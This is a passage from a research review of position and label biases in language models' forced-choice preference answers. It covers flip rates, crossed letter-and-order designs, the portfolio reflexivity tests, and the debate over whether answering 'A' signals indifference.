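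Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten pieces of advice, one for the values of each of ten world regions. They ordered the lists so that each region's advice appeared in each position equally often. If position had no effect, each region's advice would have been first in the list 10% of the times it was chosen. The actual figures were 15.6% for Confucian Asia, 15.5% for Eastern Europe and 11.4% for Nordic Europe, whose advice the models chose most often. Rahman and Salam classify the effect as negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of how far counts depart from an even spread, stayed below 0.1 for every region.

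"Negligible" accurately describes the effect of option order on the study's main finding but understates its effect on individual answers. The models chose Eastern European advice about 8.7% of the time when it was listed first and 3.6% when it was listed eighth, a ratio of about 2.4. Only 6.4% of all choices of Eastern European advice were made when it was eighth. Nordic advice received 20.2% of all choices, and Eastern European advice would not have overtaken it in any position. Each dilemma appeared in only one order, so the data can't be used to calculate a flip rate, and pooling the 17 models allows opposite biases to cancel out.

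GPT-5.2, a more recent model, had only a small position bias but often changed its answer when the options were reordered. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, had it rank five answers to each of 3,000 questions, five times per question, with a new random order each time. Depending on its position, an answer came top in 17.9–22.4% of rankings, compared with the 20% expected without position bias. But agreement between the five rankings on the best answer was only 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the five answers were about equally likely to come top, two rankings of the same answers had different winners about 23% of the time. The model ran at temperature 0, so the reordering probably caused most of this disagreement.

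### When the options are people

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés constructed for 14 jobs. The résumés' qualifications differed in known ways, and 15 domain experts checked paired versions to confirm which was stronger. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one they selected. In hiring, this effect can affect which applicant a recruiter sees first.

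If one résumé in a pair is stronger, a model whose choice changes with the order picks the weaker applicant in one of the two orders. Roy and colleagues found that order changed the choices, but that names signalling race, ethnicity or caste produced little or no bias. They also cite Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit of hiring, lending and triage decisions, in which ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic effects the audit was designed to measure.

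An uncorrected order effect can look like demographic bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swaps the two groups named in questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. On a question that offered "poor people" and "rich people", the model Laya answered "A" with probability 0.83 when A meant poor people and 0.84 when A meant rich people. Either order alone would suggest a strong stereotype, about poor people in the first case and rich people in the second. If nearly all the remaining probability goes to "B", the half-difference gives a utility gap of about 0.04, with a position premium of 1.6.

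### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from how many close pairs a study includes, because at temperature 0 only pairs with a gap smaller than the premium flip. For example, in the money experiment with no horizon, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 always chose to wait when the larger sum was $300,000 or $500,000, so all their changed answers involved the $100,000 offer. Their 92% stability therefore means that each model changed its answer in 4 of the 16 pairs with that offer (25%) and in none of the other 32.

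Ok and colleagues find the same pattern in 41 open-weight model versions and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A model's answer flips mostly on questions where it gives its two leading options similar probabilities. When a question whose answer flips is paired with one whose answer doesn't, the one that flips has the closer probabilities about 85% of the time. More accurate models' answers also flip much less (a rank correlation of −0.95). Questions of pure preference have no correct answer, so a model whose answers rarely flip on an exam may still flip often between two outcomes it values equally.

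The flip rate also rises with the number of options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) varies the number from 2 to 20 and compares the answers under an original and a shuffled order. Even with the AnyJev correction for order, the flip rate rose from 0.3% to 10.3% in one series of tests and from 0.7% to 11.3% in another. The models became less certain as the list grew, and order changes the answer more often when the model is uncertain. A flip rate for pairs is therefore a poor guide to the rate for lists of ten. The baselines also differ, because a model that chose at random would change its answer 50% of the time with two options and 90% of the time with ten.

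The answer format matters because it determines whether the model can decline to choose. In the BBQ tests, the model Jev almost always declined to name either group, and its flip rate was about 1%. Laya almost never declined, and it flipped on 22–33% of questions, depending on the category. Jev's low flip rate doesn't show that it had firmer views about the two groups, since it rarely expressed any. Forced-choice preference studies don't let the model decline, so when it has no preference, we should expect flip rates closer to Laya's than to Jev's.

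Position bias also varies widely between models asked identical questions, in both size and direction. In the money experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 favoured the first option at one to five years, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second when there was no horizon. Capable models are not always free of the bias. Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.7's perfect score at one to five years, but without a horizon its answers followed position in most pairs. Opus 4.7, also without a horizon, chose to wait 96% of the time in one order and 92% in the other.

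## Separating the label from the position

Because the standard template always lists "A" first, a model that answers "A" in both orders of the options may favour either the letter or the first position. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because new labels can remove a preference for the letter but not one for the first position.

### A two-by-two test

To separate the two biases, a researcher has to list "B" above "A" in half of the prompts. Crossing the order of the letters with the order of the options gives four prompts per pair. Let *b* be the log-odds an option gains from being listed first, and *a* the log-odds it gains from being labeled "A". The position premium in the earlier equation was *a* + *b*. The table shows how often three imaginary models choose *x* at temperature 1 if the utility gap *g* is 1.

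| First line / second line | Log-odds of *x* | Favours first place (*b* = 2, *a* = 0) | Favours "A" (*b* = 0, *a* = 2) | Favours first place and "B" (*b* = 2, *a* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. *x* / B. *y* | *g* + *b* + *a* | 95% | 95% | 73% |
| A. *y* / B. *x* | *g* − *b* − *a* | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| B. *x* / A. *y* | *g* + *b* − *a* | 95% | 27% | 99% |
| B. *y* / A. *x* | *g* − *b* + *a* | 27% | 95% | 5% |

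The usual swap uses only the first two rows. In those rows, the first two models give identical answers, and the third appears unbiased because its two biases cancel out. Adding the last two rows makes it possible to distinguish all three models.

Rows 1 and 3 differ only in the letters, so half the difference between their log-odds is *a*. Rows 1 and 4 differ only in the places, so half the difference between their log-odds is *b*. Row 2 gives a second estimate of each. If the two estimates disagree, the utility gap has changed between the normal and the reversed letters, which is possible because a list that starts with "B" is unusual.

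A study that only measures the gap doesn't need the extra prompts. The average of the log-odds in the first two rows equals *g*, because the effects of letter and position cancel. (This is the earlier half-difference, written for *x* instead of for "A".) The crossed design is for explaining a bias, choosing a remedy, or predicting what the model will do in another format. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose between texts or images, uses a smaller version. One test changes only the symbols, and another reorders the options while the letters stay in sequence. The first test measures the effect of the letter, and subtracting that from the result of the second gives the effect of position.

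Real models can be as extreme as the imaginary ones. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, started from a normal multiple-choice prompt and reversed only the letters, only the places (each letter moved with its option), or the options under fixed letters. They then counted how often the model's answer changed. These are the results for the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense:

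| Model | Only letters reversed | Only places reversed | Options swapped under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

The smallest model chose by position and the mid-sized model chose by letter, but the usual swap gives nearly the same result for both. The models answered only 44–49% of these questions correctly, about as well as guessing, so they had little else to base a choice on.

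### The dispute over letters and places

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim on this question in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, arguing that models favour particular letters more than particular positions. They tested 20 models on three exam benchmarks and calculated each model's accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer was A, B and so on. They used the standard deviation of these accuracies as their measure of bias, because an unbiased model should do about equally well on all letters.

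This spread was 5.5 points for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on the MMLU exam. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that "B" could appear anywhere in the list, the spread fell only to 5.1. The model therefore favoured certain letters wherever they appeared. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0.

Removing the letters also reduced the bias in most of the other models. The remaining bias was marginal in one Llama model but still pronounced in a larger one, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three exams. Unlike the shuffling test, the removal test also changes what the model has to write, from a letter to a whole answer, and this change may explain part of the drop.

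Wei and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They tested PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo on six benchmarks. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, reversing the options' positions changed more answers than reversing their letters. The two larger Llama 2 models were more sensitive to letters in 9 of 12 combinations.

The two studies used different measures, so both may be right, even about the same model. Zheng and colleagues calculated a spread, which, like a signed bias, detects only a consistent lean. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, as a flip rate does. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the later literature and says that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still disputed. The Llama 2 results suggest that no general answer exists, since models from one family can differ completely.

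### Labels with nothing behind them

Exam questions have right answers, and a model that knows the answer may show no bias. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, therefore removed the content. They asked 59 model versions to choose one of four labels and told them that the labels were arbitrary and carried no meaning. The order of the labels varied, and each version received 50 requests for each task and set of labels. Every answer picks out both a label and a place, so the same answers can be counted in two ways. Here are the counts for two models that chose among ZK, MP, RV and QT:

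| | Cohere Command | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 48 | 50 |
| Chose ZK / MP / RV / QT | 0 / 1 / 47 / 0 | 9 / 16 / 11 / 14 |
| Chose 1st / 2nd / 3rd / 4th | 10 / 15 / 13 / 10 | 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

Cohere's model chose RV almost every time, including all 37 times that RV was not first. Grok 3, from xAI, chose whatever stood first.

Both habits are common. Satla and Nagaraj analysed 1,053 combinations of model version, task and label set with at least 40 usable answers each. In 743 (71%), the choices were so uneven across labels that chance was an unlikely explanation. The share was 55% for arbitrary codes like RV, 79% for labels that suggest an order, such as A1, and 78% for ordinary words. On average, the most popular label received 54% of the choices, compared with 25% in an even split. Cohere's Command R Plus chose the label "risky" in 47 of 49 answers, and GPT-5.5 chose "stable"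 in 44 of 50.

For position, 711 combinations had enough data. The models chose the first option significantly more than a quarter of the time in 266 of these and significantly less in 211. Avoiding the first option is nearly as common as favouring it, so an average over models would hide much of both effects. The same combination can count towards both the label total and the position total, so the two totals can't be added.

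The experiment's prompt numbered the list from 1 to 4, so a preference for first place may partly be a preference for the number 1. Some models also rarely replied in the required format. GPT-5 did so in 11 of 2,250 requests, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the totals.

A model's preference for a label may not affect its answers once the options have content. To test this, Satla and Nagaraj gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions in four forms: the original, one with the labels shifted along the list, one with the last option moved to the front together with its label, and an exact repeat of the original. The repeat shows how many answers change when the prompt stays the same. The table gives the changes beyond that baseline, in percentage points.

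| Versions tested | Extra changes after relabelling | Extra changes after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 18 at temperature 0 (including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4) | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 at temperature 0 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 versions) | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 with no temperature specified (including o3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the first two groups, moving the options changed more answers than relabelling them, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The last group shows almost no effect of either kind. Both its models and its settings differ from those of the other groups, so we can't tell which of these explains the result.

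Relabelling the options often changed individual answers without changing overall accuracy. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right both before and after relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed, with five becoming wrong and five becoming right. Repeating the original prompt changed only four answers.

Among the 17 versions with both kinds of data, the strength of the preference for arbitrary labels had almost no correlation with the number of extra changes after relabelling (0.04, interval −0.26 to 0.33). A model's preference among arbitrary labels is therefore a poor guide to how labels will affect its answers when the options differ.

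### The same portfolio twice

The portfolio experiments of Buchanan and Foster include a test in which the options have content but do not differ. They offered 170 investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, against exact copies of themselves. Their reflexivity index measures how evenly the model divides its choices:

$$R=1-\frac{|P(\text{A})-P(\text{B})|}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

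The index is 1 if the probability is split evenly between the letters and 0 if one letter gets all of it. If the model answers only "A" or "B", the index is twice the probability of the less likely letter. A score of 0.836 therefore means a split of about 58% to 42%, and 0.01 means 99.5% to 0.5%.

The table gives the results for twelve models, along with two tests that Buchanan and Foster ran after removing the position premium.

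| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
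| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |

Nine of the twelve models score below 0.1 on reflexivity, so they nearly always give the same letter for a given pair of identical portfolios. (The researchers sampled only 20 answers per portfolio for the Claude and GPT models, but a fair coin would still score about 0.82 with that few samples, so sampling error is far too small to explain these results.) Of the seven open-weight models, all except Gemma 4 favoured the first option. Buchanan and Foster report, without giving figures, that replacing the letters with randomly selected tokens made no meaningful difference. This suggests that the preference is for the first position rather than the letter "A".

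After the correction, the models look much more rational. All twelve satisfied what economists call monotonicity in every test, giving the higher probability to a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Transitivity, here the share of preference chains (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*) that did not end in a cycle, ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. All twelve were also risk-averse, and their estimated risk aversion differed by a factor of almost four.

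The correction does not make the strength of a preference stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and in risk. In a random utility model like the softmax, this should not change the odds between the first two. Their index is 1 if the log-odds do not change. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a shift of 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6.

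Scores on the two tests have a correlation of only about 0.24 across the twelve models in the table, although Buchanan and Foster write that they are strongly related and suggest that the same sensitivity to position explains low scores on both. Gemma 2 divides identical portfolios fairly evenly but is among the models most affected by a third option, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the reverse.

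### Close options and large premiums

Preference studies rarely compare identical options, so it matters more how often position determines the choice between different ones. An appendix to the portfolio study reports this for the seven open-weight models. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and counted the pairs in which the model chose the same position both times.

| Type of pair | Average corrected gap (log-odds) | Position decided the choice |
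|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better in both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% (0 of 1,260) |
| Higher return in exchange for higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Different portfolios of equal estimated utility | 1.8 | 42% |

In the last row of the study's appendix table, the portfolios carry different risks, so the order of the list often determines how much risk the investor takes. This contradicts the main text, which describes the bias as limited to identical portfolios and therefore harmless to an investor.

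The reflexivity index predicts these rates poorly. Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity, but position decided 14% of its choices between return and risk, compared with 4% for Gemma 4, which had a reflexivity of zero. Gemma's log-odds respond almost 40 times as strongly to differences in utility as Llama's do, so its preferences usually outweigh its position premium.

The index can also exaggerate the premium. Qwen 3 14B's score implies a premium of more than 7 in log-odds between identical portfolios, but its average premium between different portfolios was 1.4. A test with identical options can show that a bias exists, but a correction should use the premium measured on the pairs under study.

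Small changes to the prompt also moved the index. Ministral 3 scored 0.088 with the standard wording and 0.725 when the researchers laid out the same figures more compactly. Gemma 2's score fell from 0.797 to 0.173 when they replaced "options" with "portfolios" and made similar small edits.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models for an explanation before the choice, the premium grew to about three times its size or more in all of them, and it also changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. The models' responses to utility also became stronger, but by less, so the influence of position grew relative to that of preference.

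### Instructions and neutral labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore position. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested this on models that judge pairs of texts. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position biases raised the second option's share of choices by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, the models chose option A only 26.6% of the time with the instruction.

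Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale. When they told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the spread across letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. The two results don't explain why such instructions fail, but they suggest that researchers should test an instruction with the exact labels they plan to use.

Another remedy is to replace "A" and "B" with identifiers that suggest no order. In Padolsey's tests, eight models together chose the second option about 61% of the time when the labels were "Response A" and "Response B", 11 points above an even split. Labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4–7 percentage points, which would still leave a noticeable bias toward the second option.

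No fixed pair of codes is safe, because a model can have a favourite among them, as Cohere's model did with RV. Researchers can get round this by drawing new codes for every question and assigning them to the options at random. A favourite code then helps each option equally often. Four limits remain:

- Random codes do nothing about position. Grok 3 would still choose the first option every time, so the order has to vary as well.
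- Averaging choice frequencies over codes weakens the measured preference just as averaging over orders does.
- A code such as "ID_123" usually takes several tokens, so a researcher can no longer read the choice from the scores of two single letters.
- Unfamiliar labels can make the task harder. Shuffling the letters lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%. Preference questions have no right answers, so a similar loss there would go unnoticed.

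*SCOPE* (2025) tested hiding the labels and shuffling the options on MMLU, both separately and together. Each change alone removed only part of the bias.

The most thorough approach is to vary every feature of the prompt and average the results, but the number of prompts grows quickly. According to *GYROval*, Brucks and Toubia varied five features, with two versions of each, and found that GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. They resolved the bias only by combining all 32 versions of the prompt. With ten repetitions of each version, that would take 320 queries per pair, compared with 20 in the protocol of *Utility Engineering*.

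## Does always answering "A" mean the model has no preference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that it does. They added Appendix G to *Utility Engineering* after critics pointed out that the order of the options often decided a model's answer. The appendix describes order effects as a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference. On this view, an indifferent model gives a placeholder, such as "A" every time, and averaging over both orders correctly records an even split.

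If this is right, order effects do little harm, because position decides the answer only when the model has no preference between the options. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, call this tie-breaking. They contrast it with distortion, in which position overrides a preference the model does have, so that it picks the option it prefers less in one of the two orders.

### The evidence in appendix G

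Mazeika and colleagues plotted two models' answers to low-confidence pairs, in which a model does not consistently choose the same outcome in both orders. The plots show five randomly chosen pairs for each model. GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". The researchers report that a model tends to lean towards the same letter across all its low-confidence pairs, as it would if it used that letter as a fixed placeholder.

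They also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money:

| Sum offered | Answer with the money first | Answer with the car first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) |

GPT-4o chose between a car and different sums of money. When the sum was clearly too small or clearly large enough, it made the same choice whichever was listed first. For sums in between, it answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000.

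Their main evidence is that, across a wide range of models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when they averaged over both option orders. They call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way to signal neutrality.

### Why distortion predicts the same results

The car example also fits a model that has a clear preference at most prices. Suppose a model is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, its utility for money in log-odds is four times the natural logarithm of the amount, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's utility. At temperature 0, this model gives all six answers in the table, and it answers "A" in both orders for every sum between about $1,420 and $6,350. Yet at $5,000 the money's utility is 2.0 higher than the car's, so if being listed first added nothing, the model would choose the money 89% of the time at temperature 1.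 With only three prices, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's "A" at $3,000 marks a point of indifference or the middle of a wide range like this one.

The shared lean towards "A" or "B" doesn't show that a model is indifferent either, because a constant position premium would also push every close pair the same way. Indifference can produce a fixed answer, as when Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios. But in the same study, position also decided some choices between portfolios with a clear utility gap, so a fixed answer need not come from indifference.

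Averaging answers across both orders should improve the scale's fit whether the model has no preference or a weak one that position overrides. In either case, an answer from a single order depends more on the order than on the outcomes, so a scale without a position term can't predict it. Averaging removes that influence.

To calculate accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues apply a threshold to each pair's choice frequencies to pick a single winner. A pair on which the model always answers "A" comes out at exactly 50%, so it has no winner, and they do not say in their description of the score how they treat such pairs. Their treatment could change the accuracy a great deal. If 20% of pairs are ties of this kind and the utilities predict 95% of the others, then accuracy is 86% when each tie gets an arbitrary winner and 95% when ties are left out, for the same utilities.

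A more informative test could use the same data to compare the log-odds of "A" between the two orders, for pairs on which the model always answers "A". If position is overriding a preference, the log-odds should be higher when the outcome with the higher fitted utility comes first, but they should be about the same in both orders if the model is indifferent.

### Improving one option slightly

Another test is to make one option a little better and ask again. If a model is indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car and choose the money in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, exact indifference can't be the explanation. If indifference explained why a model answered "A" in both orders at both $2,000 and $5,000, the model would have to value each sum the same as the car. It would then be indifferent between the two sums, but it presumably prefers $5,000.

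A tie may survive a small improvement because the improvement is too small to outweigh the position premium, which then acts as a threshold of the kind Luce described. Or the model may have what Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap, meaning no settled preference between the two options, not even indifference. Philosophers use small improvements in the same way to argue that some options, such as two very different careers, are not equally good even though neither is better. The log-odds can help separate these causes. If position is overriding a preference, each extra $100 should widen the utility gap, even while the answers stay the same. If there is no preference to override, the gap should stay near zero after small changes.

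Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a broader version of this test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, and kept 100 sets whose seven versions had a clear order from worst to best. They paired every version with each of 30 fixed outcomes and asked each question ten times in each option order, at temperature 0. A better version should be chosen over a given outcome at least as often as a worse one.

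In 25–80% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the share never fell. That figure was 10% for a model without chat training. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two versions in 99.0% of direct comparisons, but its choices against other outcomes passed the test only 41.3% of the time.

Neither tie-breaking nor a constant premium predicts these failures. With a constant premium at temperature 0, the averaged share can only rise from 0% to 50% to 100% as the option improves. But one changed answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail the test, and curves that move in only one direction still account for about 93% of the variation on average, so many of the failures must be small dips. Ajayi and colleagues also find that most choices are close to unanimous, so ties are a minor part of their data. Their overall scores don't separate out the pairs that tied in the original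 version, which are the ones that matter for the indifference hypothesis.

### Weak preferences that position overrides

Yin and colleagues tested the two readings on choices that a model makes by position. They had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, choose between résumés for a job or between paint colours for a child's room. The résumés covered four professions, and both tasks had four quality tiers, which for the colours ranged from shades such as Sky Blue at the top to Onyx and Burgundy at the bottom. The prompts asked for the name of the colour or candidate, so a preference for the letter "A" can't explain the results.

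They sort preferences into three categories by asking each question many times in both orders at two temperatures:

| Preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | The same option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Position decides, so each option wins about half the time | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Position decides, so each option wins about half the time | Each option wins exactly half the time |

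A simple example shows why the higher temperature helps. Option *x* has a utility of 5, option *y* has 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever option is first wins, with 5.2 against 5.1 or 5.3 against 5. Now add random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. When *x* is first, it wins 62.5% of the time. When *y* is first, it wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, *y* wins 62.5%, which reveals the preference. (Averaging costs nothing here because the noise is uniform. With softmax noise, the average would be closer to 50%.)

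Yin and colleagues tested twelve colour pairs, one for each model and tier. At temperature 0, the model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every pair. At temperature 1, with 600 answers per pair, the model chose one colour significantly more often in eight of the twelve pairs. The p-values match a one-sided test, and under a two-sided test only seven of these results would be significant.

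Most of these preferences were slight, such as 55% to 45%, but three were too strong to attribute to chance. Llama 3 8B chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time and Black over Hot Pink 61% of the time.

Option order clearly distorts the choice between Pale Linen and Oyster. Haiku chose the first-listed colour only 20% of the time. Combined with Pale Linen's overall share of 64%, this implies that Haiku chose Pale Linen about 94% of the time when it was second and 34% when it was first. The half-difference then gives a utility gap of about 1.0, and the premium for second place is about 1.7. Without the premium, Haiku would choose Pale Linen about 74% of the time. With the premium, Haiku at temperature 0 picks Oyster whenever Oyster is second.

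The résumé results were more mixed, with one résumé winning significantly more often in five of twelve pairs, by as much as 66% to 34%. The other seven pairs don't show indifference, because the position bias was sometimes too strong for answers sampled at temperature 1 to reveal a preference. In the main résumé test, for example, Haiku almost always chose whichever of two weak résumés was listed second at that temperature.

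Changing the candidates' names revealed other preferences besides the position bias. When GPT-4o-mini compared a woman and a man in the second-best tier, it chose the first candidate 41% of the time when the woman was listed first and 6% when the man was. Each résumé appeared equally often with each name. Haiku also favoured certain names, choosing Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons. Overall, position affected all three models' choices more than gender did.

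These results show that distortion happens, but not how often. Yin and colleagues deliberately selected pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how common such pairs are. The three models are also small and old, but the team repeated the colour test of position bias with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and found biases at least as strong.

### The favoured position changes

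A fixed "always A" code should favour the same position whether the options are good or bad. In Yin and colleagues' experiments it did not. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1:

| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
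| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

In every row, the models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare the first option with a standard learned in training, which makes them more likely to choose it if it is good and less likely if it is poor. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the results with three options, where models sometimes preferred the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time in the third tier.

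A defender of the indifference hypothesis could reply that "first" means both options are equally good and "second" means both are equally bad, but then the answer would carry information about quality and would not be a neutral placeholder. The shift also makes pooled measures misleading. Llama 3 8B chose the first résumé 43% of the time on average over the four tiers, which looks like a mild bias, but the bias was strong in every tier.

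*Utility Engineering* includes both very good and very bad outcomes, so a shift of this kind could affect its results. The paper reports a lean in one direction, but for other models and with lettered options. Splitting the low-confidence pairs by fitted utility would show whether the lean reverses for bad outcomes.

The layout of the prompt can also reverse the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two summaries of a news article they preferred. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the models favoured the summary closer to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

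Irrelevant details can also decide between options that should tie. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user had no preference between two options, such as vivid and muted colours, and asked which the user would choose. They then changed an unrelated trait, such as the user's attitude to risk. This shifted the choice probabilities by more than 15 percentage points in 38–76% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. The team calculated the shift within each option order, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored zero. The models usually reported correctly that the user had no preference, so they had understood the instruction. When the team told two models to choose the first option in a tie, 30–90% of the questions were still affected.

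*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for a fixed fallback. When the information about someone's preferences left a comparison undetermined, models almost never said they couldn't decide, and instead fell back on a lexicographic (dictionary-style) order. But this study and the one by Ren and colleagues both concern other people's preferences, and a model may handle its own differently.

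Chawla and colleagues represent indifference in their statistical model by having a language model flip a fair coin some of the time and follow its values the rest of the time. They note that models reluctant to answer a moral question may say they are picking at random. Unlike a placeholder answer, random choice is easy to recognise when a study reports results for the two orders separately.

### Offering "Equal" as an answer

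If models answer "A" only because they can't indicate indifference, adding an "Equal" option should lead them to choose it in both orders for pairs they had decided by position. The order of the options should then matter less.

Zarei and colleagues tested this with four models' summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The summaries were nearly equal in length. They showed each judge 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with and without an "Equal" option. Order disagreement is the share of pairs on which the two orders gave different results, including pairs judged "Equal" in only one order.

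| Judge and layout | Order disagreement, forced choice | Order disagreement with "Equal" | Of which "Equal" in one order only | "Equal" in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 37.7% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 39.2% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6% | 57.2% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
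| gpt-oss-120b, article first | 25.2% | 38.6% | 24.2% | 8.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, article last | 23.7% | 31.4% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0% | 0% |

When the judges could answer "Equal", order disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. The share of pairs decided purely by position fell in seven, as the indifference hypothesis predicts, but the judges often answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. "Equal" also replaced some choices that had been consistent. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same summary in both orders for 72.9% of pairs under forced choice and 48.2% when it could answer "Equal".

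DeepSeek-V3.1 is the hardest case for the hypothesis to explain. It chose by position more often than any other model, yet it answered "Equal" on only one of 2,400 pairs across the two layouts. With the article first, adding the "Equal" option raised its share of first-place choices from 75.6% to 84.5%. Either it was not indifferent, or it was indifferent but did not express this by answering "Equal".

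"Equal" answers seem to carry some information, because pairs that received "Equal" in both orders were noticeably more similar in content than pairs that received a winner in both. But under forced choice, pairs decided by position were barely more similar than those with a consistent winner. Zarei and colleagues still think the judge falls back on position when it can't easily tell the summaries apart, since nearly all their pairs were close.

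The option worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of each summary and then scored four criteria separately. Adding both the option and the analysis cut order disagreement by 44–65% compared with scoring the criteria with neither. But much of the improvement came from abstaining. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders for 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same summary in both orders for only 9–29%.

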